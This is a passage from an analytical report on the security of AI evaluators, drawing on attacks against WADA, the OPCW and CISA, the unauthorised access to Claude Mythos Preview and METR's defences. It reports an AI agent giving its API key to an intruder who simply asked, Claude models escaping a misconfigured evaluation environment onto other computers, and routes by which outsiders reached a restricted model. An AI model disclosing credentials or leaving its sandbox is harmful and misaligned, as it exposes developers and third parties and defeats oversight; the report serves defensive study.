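WADA said in its October statement that "not all data released by Fancy Bear" accurately reflected what was in ADAMS. The indictment alleges the same about "many" of the published WADA documents, while the Justice Department's press release refers to "some instances". None of the three gives an example, so the GRU may have invented diagnoses, or it may have done little more than rearrange the data when it turned database entries into PDF files. WADA and the prosecutors describe changes to the published copies, and neither alleges that anyone changed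 the records inside ADAMS.

False entries are easier to believe when the rest of the file is genuine. WADA could not easily correct a false medical record in public, because that would mean publishing the true one. It asked the people affected to report any mistakes they noticed. The Washington Times (2016) reports that James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress the year before that he feared hackers would soon alter information to compromise its integrity.

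An inspector needs to protect the integrity of its records as well as their secrecy. WADA could identify discrepancies only because it still had originals it trusted. If the stolen login had allowed the GRU to edit ADAMS, WADA would first have had to check its own copy, perhaps against backups or with the laboratories that had supplied the results.

Inspectors can prepare for this by storing a cryptographic hash of each record somewhere an intruder cannot reach. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Inspectors can recompute the hash to check that their own copy is unchanged. They can also show that a leaked file differs from the original without publishing the original, although the hash does not reveal what has changed, and harmless reformatting alters it too.

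In the WADA case, the GRU altered an inspector's evidence after stealing it. An intruder with an AI evaluator's transcripts could do the same to make a model appear to give working instructions for a weapon, and publish the altered version just before the developer released the model. The evaluator might be unable to publish the real transcript because it is hazardous or covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Changing an evaluation's result before the evaluator reports it would be harder, since the intruder would need write access to the evaluator's systems, not just read access.

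### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, 2018

The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 193 member states send the organisation confidential declarations about their chemical activities. In the spring of 2018 it was verifying Britain's analysis of the poison used in Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, and his daughter Yulia. It later confirmed that the poison was a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain holds serving GRU officers responsible for the attack. That spring the OPCW was also preparing to analyse a chemical attack of 7 April in Douma, Syria.

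OPCW (2018) reports that cyber activity against its systems increased from early that year, and the British government attributes an attempted remote intrusion in April to GRU teams working from Russia. Four GRU officers, including Morenets and Serebriakov, also travelled to The Hague.

According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, they landed at Schiphol on Tuesday 10 April with diplomatic passports, and an assistant from the Russian embassy met them. They hired a Citroën C3 on Wednesday and left it on Friday in the car park of the Marriott Hotel, which borders the OPCW's grounds. The car's rear faced the headquarters, and the antenna was hidden under a jacket.

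The equipment in the boot could identify users of the OPCW's Wi-Fi and intercept their login details. The officers could control it from a laptop or over a mobile connection, so nobody had to stay in the car. Serebriakov's backpack contained a "Wi-Fi Pineapple", a device that can imitate a familiar network so that nearby laptops connect to it. According to the indictment, teams like this one had passed the access they gained in earlier operations to colleagues in Russia, who then explored the network.

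The Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, had noticed the four men on Wednesday during its routine monitoring of foreign agents. A tip from a partner service helped the MIVD work out that they were preparing a close-access operation, and by Thursday it knew the target. It intervened at 4:45 p.m. on Friday and escorted the men out of the country the same day.

The MIVD's director said the equipment was already running by then, but the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), a letter to parliament, describes the men as still making preparations. The Dutch government says they did not get into the OPCW's systems.

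The officers tried to disable their equipment but had to abandon it. A laptop they left behind had connected to hotel Wi-Fi in Lausanne during the 2016 conference, which tied the men to the Canadian case. It also held a photograph of Serebriakov with a Russian athlete at the Rio Olympics. Morenets had kept a receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks to the airport.

They also had train tickets to Switzerland for the following Tuesday. Serebriakov had searched online for a laboratory in Spiez that tests samples for the OPCW and, according to the indictment, analysed the Salisbury poison. An inspector's contractors can hold the same evidence as the inspector, sometimes in a building that is easier to approach. The campaign continued after the expulsions, and in May, according to the British statement, GRU hackers in Russia sent OPCW employees emails that appeared to come from the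 Swiss authorities.

The exact motive is uncertain. British and American officials connect the operation with Salisbury, but Dutch officials said it was unclear whether there was a link, as Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018) reports. According to the indictment, the OPCW issued statements about its Salisbury investigation on about 11 and 12 April, before the officers parked the car. If Salisbury was the reason, the officers may have wanted the evidence behind the findings, or material to discredit them, more than advance notice of the result. Douma is another possibility, as Russia was fighting on the Syrian government's side. Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW* (2018) reports that Putin has repeatedly rejected such accusations.

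The Dutch government kept the operation secret for almost six months, then published the officers' names, faces and methods, which it called a highly unusual step. According to TechTarget, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, argued that the publication would have a practical effect because close-access operations require travel and the named officers could no longer travel for them.

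He was probably right about the travel, but exposure did not end Serebriakov's career. Since spring 2022 he has led Sandworm, a GRU hacking group that has attacked Ukrainian government agencies, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/887* (2025). The European Union has had all four men under sanctions since July 2020. Their old unit's hackers are also still active. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign* that the security firm Symantec traced intrusions at European defence companies to them between July and September 2026.

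The main consequence for the OPCW was spending on its defences. The EU contributed about €2.1 million to a two-year programme for the OPCW's cybersecurity, according to OPCW (2021).

### CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, 2024

CISA ran a programme to keep terrorists from obtaining dangerous chemicals, and plants reported to it through an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, plants reported which hazardous chemicals they had, in what quantities and containers. Those that CISA classed as high-risk also had to submit a vulnerability assessment and a security plan, which could cover fences, locks, alarms and cyber defences. For someone planning theft or sabotage, these files could replace months of reconnaissance at each plant. Of the three cases, they are the closest equivalent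 to an AI evaluator's list of known weaknesses.

The intruder entered through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, which lets staff log into an internal network from outside. Such a device must be reachable from the internet, so anyone can try to attack it. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* attributes the entry to known flaws in the product. The intruder installed a webshell, a small program that accepts commands over the web, and used it several times over two days.

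CISA noticed suspicious activity on 26 January, three days after the intrusion began. It took the system offline and called in its own threat hunters and the Department of Homeland Security's network operations centre. They found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device or copied data out of the system. The data was encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not include the keys.

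CISA (2024) nevertheless warned the plants in a letter that the intrusion may have led to unauthorised access to chemical surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans, user accounts and the personal details of people the programme had checked for terrorist links. Finding no trace of copying is reassuring only to the extent that copying would have left one, and a capable intruder may delete logs or avoid being logged. Encryption is more reassuring, since it would have protected the files even if the logs were incomplete.

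The possible exposure was large enough to count as a "major incident" under federal law. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* reports that the plants did not receive official notice until 20 June, nearly five months after CISA discovered the intrusion, although officials had acknowledged it to the press in March. CISA could not directly warn the people it had vetted because it had never collected their contact details, so it had to ask the plants to pass the message on. It also offered identity protection to people whose details the plants had submitted between December 2015 and July 2023.

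CISA has not attributed the intrusion to a state, referring only to a "malicious actor", and Dark Reading calls the intruder unknown. The motive is also unknown. A foreign state might want a list of weak points at chemical plants, but the intruder may equally have been looking for any unpatched Ivanti device, without knowing what was behind this one. The intruder did not move beyond the device, which fits either an opportunist or a spy whom CISA caught early.

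### How far the comparison with AI evaluators goes

This section covers these three cases because they are well documented. Successful operations that nobody noticed are missing, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often states attack inspectors. The first two are also not independent, since the same GRU unit carried out both and two of its officers took part in each. The two cases are good evidence of one agency's habits between 2016 and 2018, but much weaker evidence of what another state, such as China, would do.

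Russia was also a party to the disputes that WADA and the OPCW were investigating, so it had a reason to discredit the inspectors. METR and Apollo mostly test American models, and a foreign state would probably gain more by quietly stealing from them than by embarrassing them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is more like WADA, because it examines AI systems from foreign states that may dislike its findings.

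The older bodies have much more official support than most AI evaluators. Governments provide half of WADA's funding. The OPCW's *Office of Confidentiality and Security* page describes one section for information security and another for the safety of its premises, and the organization's treaty includes rules for handling confidential data. CISA advises the rest of the American government on cybersecurity, but intruders still got into one of its systems. A nonprofit evaluator may have a handful of people responsible for security, and its duty of confidentiality comes mostly from contracts with developers.

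The most important difference between the OPCW and a private AI evaluator may be state protection. The Dutch government regards the OPCW's safety as its responsibility as host country, and the MIVD, rather than the OPCW's own defences, stopped the men in the car park. A private evaluator in California or London can report a crime, and an intelligence service that learns of a plot may warn it, but no treaty obliges a government to guard its offices. Its staff may also work from home or from hotels, where a counter-intelligence service is less likely to notice intruders in a hired car.

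## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor

In April 2026, members of a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most tightly restricted models, using a contractor's access rights and an educated guess. They were hobbyists rather than state-linked intruders, and there is no sign that they used the model for attacks. But the contractor had those rights for work evaluating Anthropic's models, so this is one of the few public cases of outsiders misusing a tester's access.

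Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at hacking. In testing, it found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser and wrote working attacks, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic therefore withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. They were supposed to repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

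### The breach at Mercor

The group's guess drew on an earlier theft from Mercor, a San Francisco company valued at $10 billion. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI developers, and Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers.

The attack on Mercor started two suppliers away, with Trivy, a program that checks software for known weaknesses. In March a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy through a badly configured automatic workflow, as BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* (2026) explains. LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services, ran Trivy in its automated process for testing and releasing software, according to LiteLLM's own account in SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

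TeamPCP was therefore able to steal the token that LiteLLM used to publish new versions on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. It uploaded two malicious versions, which searched the computers that installed them for cloud passwords, server login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and AI API keys.

The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to Briefly's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, yet Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. A library like LiteLLM is useful to evaluators that test several developers' models. An evaluator that installed it during those 40 minutes could have had its keys for all those models stolen at once.

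SecurityWeek dates the LiteLLM attack to 27 March, while the blog post *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* gives 24 March. The earlier date is probably right, because a report on TeamPCP's campaign cited by the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) was already in its third version on 25 March. By 1 April Mercor had confirmed the breach, becoming the first company to publicly admit that the campaign had affected it.

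The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it at auction. The blog post breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of other files, including video interviews, passport scans and Social Security numbers. In early April, Mercor had still not confirmed how much the thieves had taken.

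Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes Lapsus$ as deliberately targeting Mercor through the LiteLLM compromise, but does not explain how Lapsus$ obtained access that TeamPCP had stolen. Lapsus$ wanted money, and none of these accounts links either group to a state.

Tom's Hardware also repeats an allegation that LiteLLM was compromised because a supplier called Delve had given it fake security credentials, apparently certificates of good practice. A false certificate can hide bad security from customers, but it doesn't give intruders access, and LiteLLM's own explanation is more plausible.

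The most valuable material at risk for the developers was information about how they train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. OpenAI continued its Mercor projects while it checked whether the thieves had any of its training data, according to Particle's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*.

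According to Fortune, reports that the thieves had customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. But if the chat group's story is true, the thieves had at least some technical details about Anthropic's models. As a customer, Anthropic could ask Mercor about its security, but it had much less influence over LiteLLM and even less over Trivy.

### How the group reached Mythos

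Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, citing documentation and one unnamed person, the contractor whose access rights the group had used. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. But most of what the public knows about the group's methods and intentions comes from the contractor, who had a reason to make them sound harmless.

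Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the central passages of Bloomberg's report. The contractor had done evaluation work for a company that gave them permission to use Anthropic's models and the software for evaluating those models. The group belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models, using bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left exposed.

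The group guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for its other models. The contractor told Bloomberg that the Mercor breach had revealed details of this format. That does not mean the group took part in the breach or had the whole stolen archive.

Developers tend to name models by a pattern, so someone who has seen several names can guess the next one. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, a software security company, said the users had reportedly needed only to change a model name. Fry had no first-hand knowledge, but his explanation fits Bloomberg's account. A correct guess would normally produce an error unless the account had permission to use that model. The system probably checked whether the contractor could enter the vendor's environment but not whether they could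 use Mythos. Anthropic has not described the fault, so this is an inference.

Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) says the group entered through Mercor's "backdoor", but Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that gave the contractor access. Mercor's only reported connection to the incident is the leaked naming format. Tom's Hardware says the contractor opened the model to colleagues, whereas Bloomberg describes the group as members of an online forum.

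The group gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and gave Bloomberg that date itself (Tech Brew, 2026). Breached.company gives 10 April but calls it launch day, so it has probably misdated the launch. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) first dates the access to "just days after" the release, then to the day of the release. The group had been using Mythos for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story.

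The contractor said the group had avoided hacking requests and asked for simple things such as websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. The contractor also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". On 22 April it told CBS News that it had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Particle's *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* describes the environment as a development system for outside vendors, separate from the systems that serve paying customers. None of these statements confirms the date, the guess, the connection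 with Mercor or the number of people involved.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien) reported in June that Anthropic had discovered the breach after two weeks and cut the group off. Anthropic very likely did cut the group off, but O'Brien gives no source for the claim that Anthropic discovered the breach. Bloomberg's story also appeared exactly two weeks after the breach, which fits the account in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart) that a reporter uncovered it.

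In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced security changes in response to incidents other than this one. In three of them, Claude models running without cyber safeguards had reached the internet, and then other people's computers, because an outside company's evaluation environment was misconfigured. A developer therefore has to worry about models getting out of a vendor's environment as well as intruders getting in.

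### Controls that would have broken the chain

Mercor might have avoided the compromise if it had waited before installing new versions of LiteLLM. Companies can "pin" a package, so that their computers keep using one approved version until somebody chooses to change it. The malicious release was available for 40 minutes, so even a one-day delay would have been enough. Waiting also delays fixes for real flaws, so a company needs an exception for urgent ones. LiteLLM could have kept its publishing token where the scanner had no access to it.

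If the server had checked each person's permission to use each model, it would have refused the group access to Mythos even after they guessed the address correctly. Anthropic could also have put a long random string in the address, which nobody could guess from earlier names. But addresses leak through logs, documents and browser histories, so a secret address is useful only in addition to a permission check.

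After Mercor confirmed its breach, Anthropic had at least six days before the launch to change its naming pattern. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that the failure was "entirely imaginable" and of a type the industry had dealt with for 20 years. Hart concludes that Anthropic should have prepared for it, especially once it knew about the Mercor breach. The criticism is fair, though Anthropic may not have known by 7 April exactly what the thieves had taken.

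A separate credential for each worker would have shown Anthropic whose account was accessing Mythos, but it can't stop a worker from lending the account to friends. A device check makes lending harder, because the server accepts the credential only from a registered computer, which proves its identity with a cryptographic key stored in its hardware. With that check, the other members could not have logged in from their own machines, though the contractor could still have typed in their requests or shared a screen with them.

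Promptly removing access rights would have helped only if the contractor no longer needed them, and the reports conflict on this. The Next Web describes the person as currently employed at a contractor, while Breached.company writes that the person's credentials "still functioned", which suggests that the work was over. If it was, rights that expired with the assignment would have blocked this route before Mythos was announced. In the terms Hurel and colleagues use for RUSI, this would be access persistence, while sharing the login would be closer to credential compromise.

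Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, as Olejnik pointed out, so an alert could have caught the group soon after it got in. An alert based on who was asking could have worked even if the group asked only for simple websites, which software that looks for hacking requests would miss. Only about 50 organisations had permission to use Mythos, so a request from anyone else was suspicious whatever it contained. If the vendor itself had permission to test Mythos, Anthropic would have needed a list of the individual testers, which is another reason to give each of them a separate credential.

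Contractors are hard to control in this way. They often work for several clients, on computers the developer doesn't manage, and when one leaves, the vendor knows before the developer does. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as ordinary and well known. An evaluator that hires freelancers for a short round of testing has the same problem as Anthropic's vendor, and probably fewer people to deal with it.

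### Could a state have done the same?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get access to the model, then China had already breached it. He reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 3,000 people had access and that each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak to anyone would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If one leak in twenty went to the Chinese state, the chance of at least one leak to China would be about 14%. A state can improve its odds by recruiting people, but a leak to hobbyists is still weak evidence of a leak to China. The group got in through a vendor, so a shorter list of partners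 might not have stopped it.

The more modest claim that a state could have followed the same route is hard to dispute. An intelligence service could have bid for Mercor's data, recruited a contractor or sent an agent to apply for the job, and then made the same guess, all without a zero-day. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at RUSI, told Hart that the case shows how many people could do this without sophisticated means, and that some of those who would want such a model have a lot of money.

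It is less clear that a state could have used the model for its own purposes without being noticed. The group stayed inconspicuous by asking little of the model. A state looking for zero-days would have had to make the requests that the group avoided, and one trying to distil the model would have needed a large number of answers. Either activity might have been detected, but Anthropic has not disclosed how closely it monitored the vendor's environment. The group also did not obtain the model's weights, so Anthropic could end its access by closing an account.

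The lack of a known state intrusion is not very reassuring either. The public learned of this group because a member talked to a reporter, and WADA learned of its intruders because they published what they had stolen, but a spy would have done neither. In September Anthropic reported that none of the misuse it described involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, apart from one case of distillation. That report could cover only the misuse Anthropic had detected, and Anthropic seems to have missed the chat group for two weeks.

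There has been one public allegation of Chinese access. On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to US citizens, and Anthropic withdrew both models. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the order. The president's adviser David Sacks publicly attributed the order to a way around Fable's safeguards and did not mention China.

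The suspicion may have concerned a customer that Anthropic had approved. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* cites a WIRED report that officials were worried about SK Telecom, a South Korean company with access to Mythos, because of its alleged ties to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access at the White House's request, and that SK Telecom denied any Chinese connections. Its parent group has major business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. If SK Telecom was the source of the suspicion, stricter checks on contractors would have made no difference, because Anthropic itself had given the company access.

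## METR: an evaluator's defences and two attacks on them

METR tests models for several of the largest AI developers, and in February 2026 it published a description of how it protects their secrets. Within three months, someone had stolen one of its API keys and a group of hackers had begun a sustained campaign against its servers. METR described both attacks in August. Nobody has linked either attack to a state, but a state could use all the same methods, so the attacks are a fair indication of the lower end of what an evaluator has to withstand.

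### The evaluation platform and its proxy

METR tests a model by giving it a task and letting it work as an agent, writing and running its own code, sometimes for days. The tests run on a platform that METR also publishes for others to install. According to METR's *Hawk*, the platform puts each test in an isolated container on rented cloud computers, manages the credentials for calling models and stores the results in a database. The isolation protects METR from the models as well as from intruders. According to METR's job advertisement *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, the models include early versions of unreleased ones, and METR treats the code they write as untrusted.

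METR's researchers send requests to developers' models through a proxy called Middleman. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, a test sends Middleman its request with a temporary token that identifies the user. Middleman verifies the token and checks whether the user belongs to a group allowed to use that model. It then adds the developer's API key, forwards the request and returns the answer. It also records each person's usage.

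With this design, researchers don't need to handle the developer's key, so someone who steals a researcher's laptop doesn't get it. The thief may get a token, but it expires, and until then it works only for the models that the researcher is allowed to use. METR can also cut off one person's access without changing a key that everyone depends on.

The chat group that reached Claude Mythos Preview found the model by guessing where it was. Middleman gives the same error whether a model doesn't exist or the user isn't allowed to use it, so users can't tell from the error whether they guessed right. For models with secret details, it also hides the developer's name from users, because the company that serves an unreleased model is usually the one that made it.

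A dishonest administrator could add a new developer to Middleman, enter the address of their own server, and wait for Middleman to send it somebody's API key. Middleman therefore sends each key only to addresses on a separate approved list. METR advises reviewing changes to that list as carefully as the appointment of an administrator.

Middleman can also replace some permanent keys with short-lived credentials, which a developer issues after Middleman proves its identity with a signed token from Amazon's cloud service. But it still uses stored keys for Anthropic's pre-release models, the keys a spy would most want, unless an administrator sets up an account for those models.

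METR also uses AI models to search and grade the transcripts of other models. Sending a transcript from one developer's unreleased model to another developer's model would disclose it to a competitor, so the platform blocks this by default unless the same company serves both models. Administrators also label the models whose answers include the raw chain of thought, which distillers try hard to extract. The software treats a missing label as unknown rather than safe.

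METR's *Security*, part of the platform's documentation, lists several remaining gaps. Users can look up their own past requests, and the platform withholds the text if the model they called returns raw reasoning. But it doesn't check whether a request to another model contains raw reasoning, which can happen when one model grades another's transcript. A test also normally carries the token of the person who launched it, so code written by the model under test could use that person's permissions. If that person is an administrator, the code could edit or delete results. METR recommends that administrators use a separate account for everyday work.

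METR wrote this documentation for anyone who installs the software. It doesn't show which of the optional protections METR has switched on, or which existed at the time of the attacks.

### Data classes and confidentiality levels

METR sorts its data and credentials into four classes.

| Class | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released | None |
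| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and transcripts from private models, or containing hidden chains of thought | Keys for unreleased models, models without production safeguards, or hidden chains of thought |
| Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

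A public model moves into the sensitive class if the developer has disabled its safeguards for METR or if a government restricts access to it. METR puts information barriers around the sensitive and highly sensitive classes and tries not to inconvenience researchers who work only with the other classes. This is a reasonable trade-off, because people tend to ignore strict rules that seem pointless. But both of the 2026 incidents began in the part of METR with the looser rules.

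METR uses a finer scale for conversations and documents, with six confidentiality levels from public to information that stays within one project. METR explained in February that chat channels and documents show their level as a prefix, so nobody has to remember it.

When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff call the developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows who it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can use the model or see its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's code. An intruder who broke into the general chat would learn that METR was testing something but not whose model it was. The codename would protect less against someone who read the chat for months, because they could match the end of a project to a developer's announcement.

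New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a list of mistakes that are easy to make. For example, a calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. An employee who says which models METR does not have reveals which ones it does have by staying silent about them, and one who bets on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge. These rules mostly prevent accidents, but they also make recruiting an employee less useful to a foreign intelligence service, since each employee knows less.

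### Logins, laptops and logs

METR's central login accepts only FIDO2, a standard that replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on a device. The website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the website's address. If a phishing email lures an employee to an imitation site, the signature contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it. If WADA had used FIDO2, the GRU's imitation of its address would have given the hackers a signature they couldn't use instead of a working password.

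FIDO2 protects the login, but malicious software on a laptop can still use a session that the employee has already opened. METR therefore restricts most services to approved devices. It also updates its computers automatically and allows them to run only listed programs and browser extensions. It encrypts some sensitive documents so that only authorised devices can read them, even if a thief copies the files from Google's servers.

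The models have further protection. Researchers can reach Middleman only by logging into METR's private network, and Middleman checks a token with every request. An intruder therefore needs both network access and a valid token to call a model.

Logs from most of METR's systems go to a central monitoring system, which checks them for signs of a hijacked account, unauthorised access to data or odd behaviour on a laptop. Employees get automatic prompts to confirm new logins, and the software escalates any alert still unresolved after 12 hours. An intruder can copy a lot of transcripts in that time, so the monitoring will sometimes limit a theft rather than prevent it.

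Regular access reviews identify permissions that people no longer need. The contractor in the Mythos case may have had such permissions.

### What the SOC 2 report covers

METR's public evidence for its defences includes a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on an organisation's security controls. Insight Assurance signed it in December 2025. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is Type 1, so it covers the design of the controls on one date, 1 August 2025, when METR had about 30 staff.

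METR described its platform and listed its controls. The accountants then judged whether those controls would give "reasonable assurance" of meeting criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants "if its controls operated effectively". Their favourable opinion depends on that condition, and they did not test whether the controls operated effectively over time.

A Type 2 report does include such a test. It covers a period, usually six to twelve months, according to Wolters Kluwer (2022). Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* explains that the auditor checks a random sample of the occasions when each control should have worked, and that the organisation can't choose the sample.

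For example, METR undertakes to remove departing employees' access within three days. For a Type 1 report, the auditor asks whether METR has a suitable procedure for doing so. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would pick some of the people who had left during the year and compare the dates they left with the dates their access was removed.

METR also chose its own controls, and some of those listed are looser than its later practice. The list allows staff to log in with some combination of passwords, extra login steps and cryptographic keys, whereas by February METR accepted only FIDO2. Two evaluators could therefore both have clean reports but very different defences. METR's report covers only the criteria for security, although the accountants' institute also has criteria for confidentiality, availability, privacy and the integrity of processing.

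The accountants examined the production platform, including Middleman, the stored results, the web viewer and the alerting software. They left out non-production accounts and developer sandboxes, where staff try things out. They also did not examine Amazon, whose cloud hosts the platform, and assumed that Amazon was meeting its security responsibilities.

No examination covers everything, and an intruder can start with whatever it left out. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, broke in through an old, non-production test account that had no second login step. The group got into the account by trying a few passwords on a large number of accounts.

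A developer can use a SOC 2 report to rule out an evaluator that lacks ordinary protections or has nobody responsible for them. The report is a poor guide to whether the evaluator could keep out a state, because the criteria don't specify what kind of attacker the controls must withstand. METR's accountants warn that people can get around controls, and that controls can become inadequate as conditions change.

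### March 2026: a stolen key

METR wrote the only first-hand account of the two attacks. Before publishing it on 31 August, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response to their comments. METR depends on those companies' trust, which gives it a reason to play down the damage, although much of what it disclosed is embarrassing. Calif, a security consultancy that works for METR, checked METR's findings about the stolen key.

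In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal machine in Amazon's cloud. The researcher had deliberately made the machine reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The machine held an API key to METR's account for public models.

The web application on the machine was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written it on request. A flaw made its login check fail open, so the check switched off without warning and let anyone in, instead of blocking all access as a well-designed check does when it breaks. The machine remained open to the internet for several days.

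METR suspects that the thief found the machine by watching for new websites. When a website obtains an encryption certificate, the issuer enters the site's name in a public log, which anyone can search for names that suggest AI agents. The thief then asked one of the agents on the machine for its API key, and the agent gave it. The thief also added their own login key to the machine so that they could come back.

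The thief used the stolen API key to run public models for three weeks. The usage had a commercial value of about $600,000, or about $28,600 a day, but it was not a direct loss because the developer had given METR the credits for free (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

METR has not disclosed what the thief did with the models. At an illustrative average price of $10 per million tokens, $600,000 would buy 60 billion tokens. That is enough for a reseller to serve many customers or for a distillation campaign, though the key did not give access to unreleased models or hidden reasoning.

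METR took three weeks to stop the thief, for reasons that probably apply to other evaluators too. Its own tests use huge numbers of tokens. When a customer sends too many requests, the developer's server returns a rate-limit error, but METR's staff were used to seeing such errors for no good reason, especially when testing unreleased models. Also, not everyone could see data on these errors in METR's usage dashboard.

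METR also lacked another warning because its credits were free. A paying customer would have received a large bill or run out of budget, but METR received no bill and, at the time, could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. A developer that gives an evaluator free usage could still set a nominal budget and warn the evaluator when that budget runs out.

The developer also appears not to have alerted METR, since METR noticed the increase itself and then informed the company. Developers can sometimes spot a theft first. In October 2026, an intruder took 29 API keys from Comet, which makes software for testing AI applications, and an AI provider alerted Comet to the unusual activity (Brinsa, 2026, *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*).

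Once METR realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's machine. It revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied it for analysis, replaced every credential on it, and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR and Calif found no sign that the thief had got any further.

The SOC 2 report did not cover the machine, because it was neither part of the production platform nor METR's own infrastructure. A Type 2 report with a perfect result would not have covered it either. For the same reason, many of the defences METR had described in February could not protect it. METR could not control which programs ran on a machine it didn't manage, and its private network did not sit between that machine and the internet.

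The thief had apparently obtained a key issued by the developer, not one of Middleman's temporary tokens, so the thief's requests probably bypassed METR's proxy. A Middleman token would have expired, and the thief would have needed access to METR's private network to use it. METR has not explained why the researcher had a developer-issued key.

The information barriers did work. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or developers' secrets, so there were none on the machine to steal. If someone working on a pre-release evaluation had made the same mistake, the thief might have obtained a key to an unreleased model. METR's classes are based on secrecy, so a key for public models ranks low, even though this one was worth more than half a million dollars to whoever held it.

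### May 2026: a campaign and an exposed database

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. METR has not said who gave the tip or what suggested a financial motive. Hackers seeking money could still sell to a state-linked buyer, but nothing in METR's account suggests there was one.

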